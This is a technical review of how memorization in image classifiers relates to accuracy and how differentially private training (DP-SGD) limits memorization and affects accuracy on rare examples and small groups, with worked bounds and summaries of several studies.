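These figures come from runs in which the researchers used group labels to choose the best model. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four datasets, but average accuracy fell on three. The results show that memorizing rare examples can be a poor substitute for learning the features they share with the rest of their class. This is consistent with Feldman's theorem, which concerns average accuracy on new data with the same mix of examples as the training data.

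### Higher accuracy with less memorization

Several recent studies report that less memorization came with better accuracy. Wang and colleagues gave their CLIP model five captions per photograph instead of one, which lowered average memorization from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1% to 64.9%. Adding noise to the model's internal representation of the captions had a similar effect. *MultiMem* (2026) also reports less memorization and better accuracy after regrouping the training data during training. These methods reduced memorization only slightly, at least in the CLIP experiments, and they also gave the model more varied data. The results do not show that a model could do as well with almost no memorization.

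*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* tries to suppress memorization directly. The method gives each training image a second, random label and adds a small layer to predict it from the network's features. The random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images. On ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels. The researchers then penalised the rest of the network whenever the layer predicted the random labels correctly.

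On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5% and lowered training accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it lowered test accuracy for two kinds of network and left training accuracy unchanged. The drop was smaller on Barz and Denzler's duplicate-free test set, so duplicates explain some of it. The researchers attribute the rest to CIFAR-100's small number of images per class. On subsets of ImageNet, the penalty improved accuracy only when the subset was a large part of the full dataset. It also helped substantially when the researchers added wrong labels to ImageNet.

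The ImageNet result is the best evidence here against a general need for memorization, but it has several weaknesses:

- The penalty on the last layer moved some memorization to earlier layers. Penalising all twelve layers removed it from the output of every layer, and test accuracy then did not improve.
- An attack that tries to tell training images from new ones was right 64.3% of the time without the penalty and 62.3% with it, so the network still revealed nearly as much about its training set.
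- The baseline overfitted heavily, with about 93% training accuracy and 67% test accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% on the same test, so the penalty may only have made up for weak regularization.

The extra layer also measures something different from Feldman's score. On CIFAR-100, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.08 between the two. They argue that Feldman's score mostly reflects whether a network can predict an image's label from the other images, while theirs shows whether the network has stored the image at all. Feldman's score is more relevant to test accuracy because the theorem is about fitting labels. The average Feldman score is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, so the penalty lowered it on ImageNet but raised it on CIFAR-100, where the features identified individual images less well and the network depended more on having seen each image's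 label.

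## How does private training keep a network from memorizing rare examples?

Differential privacy limits how much one training example can change the probability of any outcome, including whether the network labels that example correctly. This limits memorization for every network and dataset, tightly at ε = 1 and fairly loosely at ε = 8. Clipping and noise can also keep memorization well below this limit, and researchers have recently used theories of small networks to try to explain how.

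### The limit in the definition

Suppose that networks trained without a certain photograph label it correctly with probability p. Let p′ be the same probability when the photograph is in the training set, so that p′ − p is its memorization score. Applying the definition of differential privacy to all the networks that get the photograph right gives

p′ ≤ exp(ε) · p + δ

Feldman proves a version of this bound even for a much weaker guarantee that hides only the training labels, and only from someone who sees a single prediction.

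With ten equally likely classes and no way to predict the label, p is 10%. At ε = 1 the bound is 27%, so the network gets the photograph wrong in at least 73% of training runs. At ε = 8 the bound is far above 100%, so it doesn't limit how often the network gets the photograph right. Applying the definition to the chance of a wrong answer instead limits the chance of a right one to 99.97%, which is hardly more useful.

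Feldman also shows that the memorization score is at most exp(ε) − 1 + δ. The score cannot exceed 1 by definition, so this bound has no effect once ε is above about 0.69.

### A tighter limit for Gaussian noise

These bounds are loose because Gaussian noise reveals much less than the worst procedure that satisfies a given (ε, δ). *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes the protection with a single number, μ. Suppose an observer sees one number drawn from one of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1 and centres μ apart, and has to guess which curve it came from. Training satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if telling whether any one example was in the data is at least as hard as telling the two curves apart.

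The limit on memorization follows in three steps.

1. Treat "the network labels the photograph correctly" as the observer's evidence that the photograph was in the data. The false alarm rate is then p and the detection rate is p′.
2. In the bell-curve problem, the best strategy is to choose the higher curve whenever the number exceeds a threshold. A false alarm rate of p puts the threshold at −Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the reverse.
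3. The higher curve has its centre at μ, so a draw from it exceeds the threshold with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ).

No network can do better than this observer, so

p′ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + μ)

*Gaussian Differential Privacy* also gives the link between μ and the usual privacy budget:

δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − exp(ε) · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

For δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives μ ≈ 0.27 at ε = 1, 0.72 at ε = 3 and 1.67 at ε = 8. When p is 10%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.28, so p′ can be at most Φ(−1.01), or 16%, at ε = 1 and Φ(0.38), or 65%, at ε = 8. The table gives the highest possible p′ for other values of p.

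| Correct without the example (p) | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (a guess among 1,000 classes) | 0.2% | 0.9% | 8% |
| 1% (a guess among 100 classes) | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 10% (a guess among 10 classes) | 16% | 29% | 65% |
| 50% | 61% | 76% | 95% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% | 99.8% |

Memorization is therefore hardest on the examples that most require it, those whose labels the network is unlikely to guess. Better features raise p, which leaves the network less to memorize. The clipping threshold, batch size and network design can also affect p, but they don't change the limit for a given p and μ.

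The limit also caps the memorization score at 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is about 0.11 at ε = 1, 0.28 at ε = 3 and 0.60 at ε = 8. The average score is roughly training accuracy minus test accuracy, so at ε = 1 the average gap cannot exceed about 11 points. An ordinary network on CIFAR-100 has a gap of about 24 points. At ε = 8 the guarantee would allow that gap but still rule out the many individual scores near 1 that ordinary training produces.

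Calculations based only on the definition of differential privacy overstate how much DP-SGD can memorize. Feldman illustrates the effect of privacy on accuracy with ε = ln 6, or about 1.8. At that ε, the definition allows a network to label a singleton (the only training example of its kind) correctly up to 60% of the time in a ten-class problem. With the Gaussian noise that DP-SGD adds, the limit is about 20%.

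The Gaussian limit only approximates DP-SGD's privacy, because random sampling of batches gives a slightly different privacy curve. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) describes DP-SGD as μ-Gaussian private "asymptotically", meaning that the match improves with more steps. The approximation is poor when σ is small, as in VaultGemma's training. A stated ε of 8 also does not imply μ = 1.67 for other private methods, which may give weaker protection at the same ε.

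### Several similar examples

A subpopulation with a few training examples is much easier to learn than one with a single example. According to *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, a procedure that is μ-private for one example is kμ-private for a group of k. The table shows the highest possible probability of a correct label when the training set contains k similar examples and the network would otherwise guess among ten classes.

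| Similar examples | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 29% | 65% |
| 2 | 23% | 56% | 98% |
| 3 | 32% | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 52% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 92% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The guarantee seriously restricts only singletons at ε = 8, while at ε = 1 it restricts groups of five and more. Feldman extends the simpler bound to groups of k examples by multiplying ε by k, but at ε = 1 that bound exceeds 100% for three examples.

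These are upper limits, reached only if all k examples push the network's parameters in the same direction, each as strongly as clipping allows. Photographs of the same bird species from different angles would probably fall short of these limits, while copies of one photograph might come close.

### The trace of one example

The same limit can be calculated from the training settings. One example's largest possible total push, divided by the accumulated noise in the same direction, is q√T/σ, which is approximately μ when σ is not too small.

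Tang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 for 2,468 steps, with a sampling rate of 0.082 and a noise multiplier of 2.6. Each image entered about 202 steps, so it could move the sum of all the averaged gradients by at most 202 × C/B. The noise in that direction added up to 2.6 × √2,468 × C/B, or about 129 × C/B. The ratio of the image's maximum effect to the noise is 1.57, close to the μ of 1.67 that follows from ε = 8.

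A single image can leave a trace about 1.5 times the standard deviation of the noise. A pattern that 100 images share could leave a trace about 157 times that standard deviation, which the noise can barely disturb. At a fixed ε, longer training does not strengthen the trace of a single image.

The real trace of a rare image is probably weaker than this maximum, for several reasons:

- The image's gradient falls below length C as the network fits the image better.
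- The direction of the gradient changes as the rest of the network changes, so pushes from different steps do not fully add up.
- Common images can push the other way. Clipping bias lets many small gradients outweigh one clipped gradient, which undoes part of the trace.

The privacy guarantee only sets a maximum size for these effects. Researchers try to work out their actual size by tracking what a simple network learns at each training step.

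### Learning by signal and learning by pattern

*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one trainable layer of ReLU filters. The network is trained on artificial images with two patches. One patch contains the class signal, which is identical in every image of the class, and the other contains a random pattern that differs from image to image. Patterns from the same class vary in similar ways that differ from those of other classes, so a network that has memorized enough training patterns can use them to recognise the class. Zhang and colleagues call these patterns "noise", but "pattern" avoids confusion with the noise that DP-SGD adds.

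The network can therefore recognise a new image by its signal or by its pattern. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with handwritten 3s from MNIST. They suggest that the network recognises the neatly written ones by their signal and the oddly written ones by memorized patterns.

Their main theorem bounds the test error for each route. For images of class k, the error is at most the sum, over every other class j, of exp(−c·R²), where c is a constant. The ratio R is

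- signal route: R = (n_k·Λ·u² − n·s·u·√(2 ln(2/β))) / D
- pattern route: R = (L·√n_k·Λ·H − n·s·h·√(d + L²)) / D

The symbols have the following meanings:

- n is the number of training images and n_k the number in class k.
- u is the length of the signal.
- H is the overall strength of the class's patterns, and h is their strength in the strongest single direction.
- Λ is a clipping factor equal to C divided by the combined size of signal and pattern, so classes with larger signals and patterns lose more to clipping.
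- s is the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the averaged gradient.
- d is the number of values in a patch.
- β is the probability that the bound fails.
- L measures how strongly an image's pattern agrees with the weights of a network trained without privacy.
- D grows with the similarity between the patterns of different classes and with the privacy noise.

The signal is the same in every image, so 100 images contribute 100 times as much as one. The patterns vary at random from image to image, so their contributions partly cancel and 100 images contribute only about 10 times as much as one.

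Privacy noise also reduces learning more by the pattern route than by the signal route. The signal lies along a single direction, where the noise is multiplied by √(2 ln(2/β)), or about 3.3 for β = 1%. A pattern is spread over all d values, so the noise is multiplied by at least √d, or about 32 when d is 1,000. With these values, if u and h are equal, the amount subtracted for noise is about ten times as large for patterns as for the signal. Clipping reduces learning by both routes, since Λ multiplies the first term in each.

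### How far the theorem goes

Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD's test error is higher on long-tailed images than on the whole class, but their theorem does not prove this because it gives only upper bounds on the two errors. If one error is at most 30% and the other at most 10%, the first could still be 2% and the second 8%. The two bounds also contain different unknown constants.

A further reason for doubt is that every artificial image in the model, including the long-tailed ones, contains the full class signal. A private network that has learned the signal could therefore classify the long-tailed images correctly too, and the pattern bound leaves out this effect. The theorem also defines a long-tailed image as one whose pattern agrees strongly with what an ordinary network has learned for the correct class, so such images could be easier than average to classify in this model.

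Zhang and colleagues add that more unusual images, those with a larger L, lower the test error bound in ordinary training but not under heavy privacy noise. However, the pattern bound holds only when the patterns outweigh the noise. Otherwise, the theorem gives no bound for these images, so it cannot show what happens to them.

Their synthetic experiment is more direct evidence. They created 500 training images in five classes, with 1,000 values per patch, and trained networks for 20 epochs with C = 1 and batches of 256. They varied the signal strength from 0 to 3.8. They also varied a ratio, from 0 to 1,400, that measures how much more alike patterns are within a class than between classes.

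Without privacy, networks had fairly low test error even when the signal was almost absent, as long as the ratio was high. At ε = 8, networks were nearly as accurate as possible when the signal was strong, but accuracy fell sharply when it was weak, whatever the ratio. Zhang and colleagues also tracked how well the filters matched the signal and the training patterns. The two matches were about equally strong without privacy. With privacy, the filters matched the patterns far less than the signal, and their match to the patterns was sometimes negative.

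The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because 500 images is very few for private training. By the approximation above, ε = 8 requires a σ of about 2 over the roughly 39 steps. If each class has 100 filters, the network has half a million parameters, and the noise vector is more than five times as long as the longest average gradient that clipping allows. With a larger dataset and the same ε, private training would impair memorization less.

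### MNIST and CIFAR-10

Real images have no separate signal and pattern patches, so Zhang and colleagues estimate rarity indirectly. For each test image, they calculate how much removing it would change the covariance matrix of its class, which records how pixel values vary together. They treat the images with the largest effect as long-tailed. They then train LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, and SmoothNet, a network designed for private training, on CIFAR-10.

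Without privacy, accuracy was almost the same on the images with the highest and lowest scores, but at ε = 8 it was much lower on those with the highest scores. This agrees with the theory, but another explanation is possible, because the score picks out images that differ from the rest of their class, and such images are harder for any weaker network. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the ordinary networks had memorized particular training images in order to classify them. A useful comparison would be to stop training an ordinary network early, when it matches the private network's overall accuracy. If it lost just as much accuracy on the unusual images, the loss would not be specific to privacy.

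### The feature-to-noise ratio

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, study a similar network with two classes. Each class has a common feature and a rarer one, and every image contains one of the two and a patch of random values unrelated to the class. They define the feature-to-noise ratio F as the length of the feature vector divided by s, the standard deviation of the privacy noise. Their upper bound on the test loss for images with a particular feature is the sum of three terms.

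| Term | Size, up to a constant | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing error | exp(−constant · Λγu²T/m) × starting loss | Shrinks quickly as the number of steps T grows |
| Generalization error | 1/(√n · γΛ) | Shrinks with more training images n |
| Privacy protection error | m/(ΛγF) | Shrinks with less privacy noise |

Here γ is the share of training images that contain the feature, u is the feature's length, Λ is again the clipping factor, and m is the number of filters per class. More steps require more noise at a fixed ε, so the privacy term grows as √T while the vanishing error shrinks.

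In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, the privacy term is about 13 times as large for the smallest group of images as for the largest. The four groups have feature lengths of 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and make up 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the data. The patch of random values has a typical length of 2, which sets the clipping factor for each group. The smallest group's share of the data contributes a factor of 4 to the difference, and its weaker feature contributes a factor of 8. Clipping reduces the difference by a factor of 2.4, because the group with the strongest feature has the longest gradients and clipping shortens them more.

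In Xu and Chen's experiment with 450 training images, the groups with stronger features had lower test loss, and the differences between groups widened as the privacy noise increased. Xu and Chen also find that a gradual rise in loss can produce a sudden fall in accuracy, because an image stays correctly classified until the noise outweighs its feature.

Unlike Zhang and colleagues, Xu and Chen also prove a lower bound on the expected loss. Its privacy term is proportional to 1/(γF²), so a rare or weak feature must sometimes lower accuracy. In principle, one could prove that one group does worse than another by showing that the first group's lower bound is above the second group's upper bound, but the unknown constants make this hard to check. The lower bound also has a subtracted term proportional to 1/(γ√n), which can make the bound negative for small groups.

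### The padding experiment

To test the theory on real images, Xu and Chen treated the object in an image as the feature and the background as noise. They added a border in the background colour and shrank the result to the original size, so the object took up less of the image. They trained networks at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵ with C = 0.1 and batches of 256, and averaged the results of three runs. The vision transformer in the last row is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

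| Test accuracy at ε = 3, by padding ratio | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |
| MNIST, vision transformer | 93% | 93% | 93% | – | 91% |

Accuracy falls as the object shrinks, as the theory predicts. But shrinking an image also removes detail, which would lower accuracy even without privacy, and Xu and Chen give no results for ordinary training on the padded images. The loss of detail matters most for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. If the padding ratio is the share of the image's area taken up by padding, a ratio of 75% leaves an object about 16 pixels wide. Ordinary networks would probably still read most digits at that scale, so the MNIST result is better evidence for an effect of privacy. The vision transformer lost 2 points and LeNet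 lost 11, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the network.

Xu and Chen also varied the number of training examples of the digit 5 while keeping 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on 5s at ε = 3 was 97% with 3,000 examples, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100. The privacy guarantee does not require the fall to 71%, because at ε = 3 it barely restricts what a network can learn from even ten similar examples. Some ways of writing a 5 may have only one or two examples among the 100, and the guarantee would restrict what the network learns from those. An ordinary network would also do worse with so few 5s, but again there is no comparison with one trained on the same examples.

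In a third experiment, Xu and Chen trained networks without privacy on ordinary public images, then adapted them privately using some of the other images from the same collection, which they had rotated. With no rotation, a ResNet-18 reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 66% with a rotation of 22.5 degrees, 43% with 45 degrees and 37% with 67.5 degrees. The last two are below the 58% that the small convolutional network reached from scratch, although the networks differ. Pre-trained features therefore seem to help much less when the private images look different from the public ones.

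### What the two theories leave out

Neither theory covers singletons, the examples that matter most in Feldman's argument. In Xu and Chen's bound, a feature that appears in one training image has γ = 1/n. The generalization term is then proportional to √n, so it grows with the dataset and the bound is uninformative even without privacy noise. The smallest group in their synthetic data has about 50 images. Zhang and colleagues define rarity by how unusual an image's pattern is, and argue that being atypical matters more than being infrequent. A singleton from a subpopulation that is common in new data may not be unusual by that measure.

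Both theories also assume that the loss on every test image stays above a fixed positive number. That is plausible for a private network but not for an ordinary one that classifies easy images with near certainty, so the theories are less suited to comparing the two. Both require each batch to contain a fixed share of the dataset. The networks in both theories have only one trainable layer, whereas Feldman and Zhang found that most memorization in a ResNet-50 happens in the layers that compute its features. Xu and Chen acknowledge that larger networks may learn in more complex ways.

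### When privacy noise helps

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, prove that a private network can sometimes classify new images better than an ordinary one. Like the others, their setting has two classes, a signal patch, a pattern patch and one trainable layer, but its patterns are unrelated to the class. Memorizing them lowers the training loss but cannot help the network classify new images.

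When the signal is weak compared with the patterns, ordinary gradient descent memorizes the patterns and hardly learns the signal. Shi and colleagues prove that its training loss can get as small as desired while its test error stays at least 11%. Under a second set of conditions, which can hold at the same time as the first, private gradient descent that stops early has a test error of at most 1%.

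The advantage comes from the activation function. Shi and colleagues use a smoothed version of ReLU that is almost flat for small positive inputs. At the start of training, the filters respond so weakly to the signal that they are in this flat part, where the gradient is tiny and learning is slow. The privacy noise pushes some filters past it, and their response to the signal then grows normally. Standard ReLU has no flat part for positive inputs, so it might not show the same advantage. Noise without any privacy guarantee should work just as well.

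In their experiment, Shi and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 images with a signal of length 1 and patterns of three different strengths.

| Standard deviation of pattern values | Ordinary gradient descent | Private gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 95% |

The privacy of these runs is doubtful because the method adds noise without clipping gradients. It relies on the images following the assumed distribution, which limits how long the gradients are likely to be, but a differential privacy guarantee has to hold for any image. Shi and colleagues also do not state ε for the experiment. Their formula gives about 42 for 100 steps with the strongest patterns and δ = 10⁻⁵.

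Zhang and colleagues conclude that DP-SGD lowers accuracy on long-tailed data, although Shi and colleagues describe their paper as showing that DP-SGD can improve it. The two theories give different answers mainly because they make different assumptions about an image's individual details. In Zhang and colleagues' model, these details help to identify the image's class, so a network loses accuracy when it cannot memorize them. In Shi and colleagues' model, the details are irrelevant, so the network loses no accuracy and may gain some. Real datasets contain both kinds of detail.

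A private network may not avoid useless memorization either. *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (2025) proves, for a related two-layer network, that if ordinary training memorizes irrelevant patterns, private training does so too once ε exceeds a threshold, which falls as the training set grows. According to the paper, the private network can then fit its training images from the patterns alone. The Gaussian limit rules this out under a strong guarantee. With two classes and no knowledge of the signal, a network guesses correctly half the time, so DP-SGD can label at most about 61% of its training images correctly at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 95%, so a network could still memorize most of its training set, whether or not that memorization is useful.

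## Which test examples and groups lose the most accuracy?

Private training loses the most accuracy on images that look unlike the rest of their class. It often loses extra accuracy on small groups too, such as a digit or a skin colour with few training images. The extra loss varies widely between training recipes, and some small groups lose no extra accuracy.

Studies often group together rare classes, rare subpopulations and hard examples. A rare class has few training images. A rare subpopulation, such as 1s written with a serif, is a small group within a class that may itself be common. A hard example is an image that most networks have difficulty classifying, perhaps because it is ambiguous or mislabelled, and it can come from a class with thousands of images.

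The Gaussian limit shows that the privacy guarantee hardly restricts what a network can learn from 500 images of one digit. So if a private network does badly on that digit, the likely causes are clipping, noise and poor settings.

### Ranking single images

Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, trained networks with DP-SGD at increasing values of ε to measure how typical each image is. An image's score is the smallest ε at which a network classifies it correctly, provided that 90% of the less private networks also classify it correctly. Typical images get low scores because networks can classify them correctly even when trained with heavy clipping and noise.

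They compared this ranking with four others that do not involve privacy:

- the smallest change to the pixels that makes a network change its answer
- how much a network's output for the image changes after further training on other images
- how well networks of different sizes agree on the image
- how confident those networks are on average.

All five rankings were strongly correlated. The least typical images include a 9 labelled as a 3, and "shirts" that look like T-shirts or dresses. People largely agreed with the rankings in a study where 400 participants each saw nine images of one class and picked the best or the worst. The images they picked as worst were mostly ones that the rankings placed low.

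Private networks fail mainly on images that look odd to people and are also hard for other networks to classify, so these failures may not be specific to privacy.

Disagreements between the rankings are more informative. Carlini and colleagues looked for images that the private ranking placed in the bottom quarter and the other measures placed in the top half. On MNIST, these included every 1 with a serif. Ordinary networks learn serif 1s easily, but private ones learn them only with a large ε, as one would expect for a rare subpopulation.

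Carlini and colleagues also found images that ordinary networks classify with high confidence but that rank low on both privacy and closeness to other classes. Many of these, such as shirts that look like dresses, are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. About 10% of the 5,000 least typical images in FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 were of this kind. The researchers argue that a private network that fails on serif 1s is not necessarily worse, because unusual examples are harder to protect, but this argument is less convincing when the unusual examples are people's faces.

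### Small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested six tasks and showed that private training can widen accuracy gaps between groups.

| Task | Large group | Small group | ε | Effect of private training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | target below 10 | larger drop for darker-skinned faces |
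| Age from faces | larger combinations of age, gender and skin colour | smaller ones, out of 72 | target below 10 | lower accuracy on smaller combinations |
| Positive or negative tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | almost no errors on the large group, much larger drop on the small one |
| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | little loss on large classes, significant loss on smaller ones |
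| Next word in Reddit posts | users with very small vocabularies | users with 500 to 1,000 distinct words | above 10 | higher accuracy for the former, lower for the latter |
| Handwritten digits | about 6,000 of each other digit | 500 8s | 6.23 | 2s fall from 99% to 98%, 8s from 97% to 77% |

Some of these results are weaker than they look. The face test set had 5,000 images in the same proportions as the training set, so only about 83 showed darker-skinned people. An accuracy of 80% on that many images has a standard error of more than four percentage points. The darker-skinned faces also came from a different collection than the other faces. In the tweet experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov made the task easier by adding an emoji to 90% of tweets that matched each tweet's class and dialect, so the network may have relied more on the emoji than on the language.

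A group's size did not fully determine how much accuracy it lost. Reptiles were a fairly small class, but both the private and the ordinary network did well on them. The face and species networks started from public ImageNet features, so public pre-training did not remove the gaps in these experiments.

The digit experiment also tested clipping and noise separately. Accuracy on 8s was 97% with neither, 93% with clipping alone, 93% with noise alone, and 77% with both. Using both lowered accuracy by 20 points, 12 more than the sum of their separate effects.

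The gradient lengths suggest that the 8s lost accuracy because the network still needed large corrections on them, but clipping cut each correction to length 1 and the noise kept disturbing the little progress that remained. In ordinary training, the average gradient length for the 8s started at about 12 and fell below 1 within ten epochs. With clipping alone, it started at 116 and fell below 20 after 50 epochs. With clipping and noise, it reached 170 and was still 110 after 60 epochs, while the average for the other classes settled at about 11.

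Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov then found that larger batches narrowed the gap but raised ε, and that longer training did not close it. With only 50 images of 8s, the private network could not learn the class at any ε below 10.

### Medical records and X-rays

In *Chasing Your Long Tails*, Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues (2020) did not find similar gaps in medical data, though they had expected to. They trained networks on 112,120 chest X-rays, comparing male and female patients, and on the records of 21,877 intensive-care stays, comparing white and Black patients. Private training barely changed the gaps on four standard measures of group fairness.

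The probable reason is that the private networks had become nearly useless for everyone. On the X-rays, average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.49 at ε = 0.84, which is no better than guessing. It was already 0.51 at an ε of about 174,000, which offers no meaningful privacy, so the training recipe must have caused most of the drop. Mokhtari and colleagues later trained private networks that reached an AUC of about 0.8 on a different X-ray collection at ε between 1 and 8.

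The intensive-care data give some evidence about rare classes. Suriyakumar and colleagues used logistic regression to predict two outcomes for the same patients, both at ε = 3.54. Private training lowered AUC from 0.82 to 0.60 for death, which is rare, and from 0.69 to 0.60 for a stay longer than three days, which is common. They attribute the larger fall to the rarity of deaths. Since both models ended at 0.60, part of the difference is that the mortality model started with a higher AUC.

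The same study also estimated how much each training patient helped or harmed predictions for others. Without privacy, Black training patients were the most helpful group for predicting the deaths of Black test patients. With strong privacy, white patients were both the most helpful and the most harmful group. The averages do not clearly support this, because influence varied widely between patients and the average influence of white patients on Black patients turned negative. The method worked only for logistic regression.

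### Why some groups lose more

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, split the extra loss that one private step causes for a group into a clipping part and a noise part. Let a be the group's average gradient, g the average gradient of all the data, and g′ the same average after clipping. For a small learning rate η, the clipping part is about

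η · (a·g − a·g′)

This is positive when the clipped update leaves the group with a higher loss than the true update would. Clipping can therefore help one group while hurting another. In the nine-and-one example at θ = 1, g is 0 and g′ is 0.8. The rare point has a gradient of −9, so clipping raises its loss by 7.2η, while each common point has a gradient of 1, so clipping lowers its loss by 0.8η.

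The noise part is the same noise cost as before, η²s²(h₁ + … + h_d)/2, except that the curvatures h are those of the group's own loss. In a linear classifier, an example's total curvature is proportional to

|x|² · (1 − p₁² − p₂² − …)

where |x| is the length of the input and the p's are the predicted class probabilities. With two classes, the factor in brackets is 0.5 for an image at the decision boundary (50% each) and about 0.02 for one classified with 99% confidence. Noise therefore costs the borderline image about 25 times as much. Groups with long inputs or many borderline examples lose most.

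Tran and colleagues found that group size mattered less than gradient length in their experiments. Their theorem on clipping, however, is of little use for small groups. It assumes a convex loss and gives a condition under which one group must lose more than another. To meet that condition, a group with 1% of the data would need an average gradient longer than 250 times the clipping threshold C plus about 250 times the length of the other group's average gradient.

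Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, argue that clipping long gradients does harm mainly by turning the update in the wrong direction. A higher learning rate can make up for an update that is too short, but not for one that points the wrong way. To test this, they trained two networks without noise on MNIST, with the 8s reduced to about 1% of the data. One network took steps with the true direction and the clipped length, and the other took steps with the clipped direction and the true length.

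| Error introduced | Accuracy on 2s | Accuracy on 8s | Loss on 8s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 99.0% | 93.5% | 0.005 |
| Direction only | 96.8% | 84.1% | 0.518 |

One remedy is to scale all gradients by the same factor, which preserves the direction of their average. The method multiplies each gradient by C/Z, where C is the clipping bound and Z is an estimate of the longest gradient in the batch. Gradients longer than Z are instead cut to length C. The method updates Z during training with a noisy count of the gradients near or above it.

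| Test accuracy | CelebA faces, no glasses | CelebA faces, glasses | MNIST 2s | MNIST 8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 95.8% | 89.7% | 98.0% | 84.3% |
| DP-SGD, C = 1 | 86.5% | 74.0% | 89.0% | 26.3% |
| Global scaling with adaptive Z | 94.2% | 84.5% | 92.0% | 65.5% |

The CelebA task is to tell men from women, and people with glasses are the small group. The CelebA runs have ε = 2.49, and the MNIST runs have ε = 5.90. Global scaling helped every group, especially the small ones.

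The remedy is equivalent to ordinary DP-SGD with a higher, adaptive clipping threshold Z and a learning rate multiplied by C/Z, because clipping at Z and multiplying the result by C/Z gives exactly the same gradients and noise. The results support the view that a low threshold harms small groups, but well-tuned standard DP-SGD might do as well as the remedy.

Noise also affects small groups directly, because a small group adds little to each batch. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's digit experiment, an average batch of 256 held two or three 8s. Together they could shift the sum of clipped gradients by at most about 2.3, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction. Over the 12,800 steps of training, 500 images whose gradients all pointed the same way would still have a combined effect more than 300 times as large as the accumulated noise. Noise can overwhelm a group of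 that size only if its gradients point in many different directions, so a varied class suffers more than a uniform one. The 2026 theories of two-layer networks also link the damage to weak features and unusual patterns, as well as to low frequency.

### A lower bound for rare subpopulations

*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) proves that an accurate private algorithm must sometimes do much worse on rare subpopulations. Like Feldman, it treats each subpopulation as a single point whose label reveals nothing about the others. A few subpopulations are common, and the remaining N are minorities that together make up a share p of the data.

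Their key lemma applies to subpopulations with fewer than about 0.69/ε training examples. A private algorithm gets such a subpopulation wrong more than (1 − f)/3 of the time, where f is the probability of the most likely label before training. With ten equally likely labels and ε = 0.1, the error rate is above 30% for subpopulations with up to five examples. At ε = 1, the lemma covers no subpopulation in the training set, but the Gaussian limit still implies an error rate of at least 48% for subpopulations with five examples.

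A simple algorithm from the paper shows how error depends on subpopulation size. It flips each training label in a two-class problem with probability 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. The vote is wrong 47.5% of the time for a subpopulation with one example, about 45% with five, about 6% with 1,000, and almost never with 6,000.

In one theorem, Sanyal and colleagues assume that a private algorithm never errs on a subpopulation with two or more training examples, and show that it can then have an overall error below 2.5% and still do at least 50 percentage points worse on the minority subpopulations. However, no algorithm with their values of ε and δ can meet that condition. If a subpopulation has two examples, changing both labels would have to change the answer with certainty, but with ε = 1.11 and δ = 0.01, an answer that never occurs with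 one pair of labels can occur at most about 4% of the time with the other.

A second theorem allows some mistakes on common subpopulations and is more useful. It guarantees a gap between minority and overall error of at least

(1 − f) · (1 − p) · γ / 3

where γ is at most 1 and grows as ε shrinks or as the minority subpopulations become more numerous. With ten labels and p = 0.2, the guaranteed gap can reach 24 points. Privacy does not cause all of it. The theorem assumes that each minority subpopulation has at most one training example on average, so at least 37% of them have none, and an ordinary algorithm would also have to guess their labels.

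Sanyal and colleagues also tested real images from CIFAR-10, using Feldman and Zhang's scores to identify memorized training images and the test images that depend on them. Among networks with at least 75% overall accuracy, the accuracy gap between these test images and the rest grew as ε fell. At very small ε the gap closed because the networks did badly on everything. A useless classifier can easily have equal accuracy across groups, as the chest X-ray results also showed.

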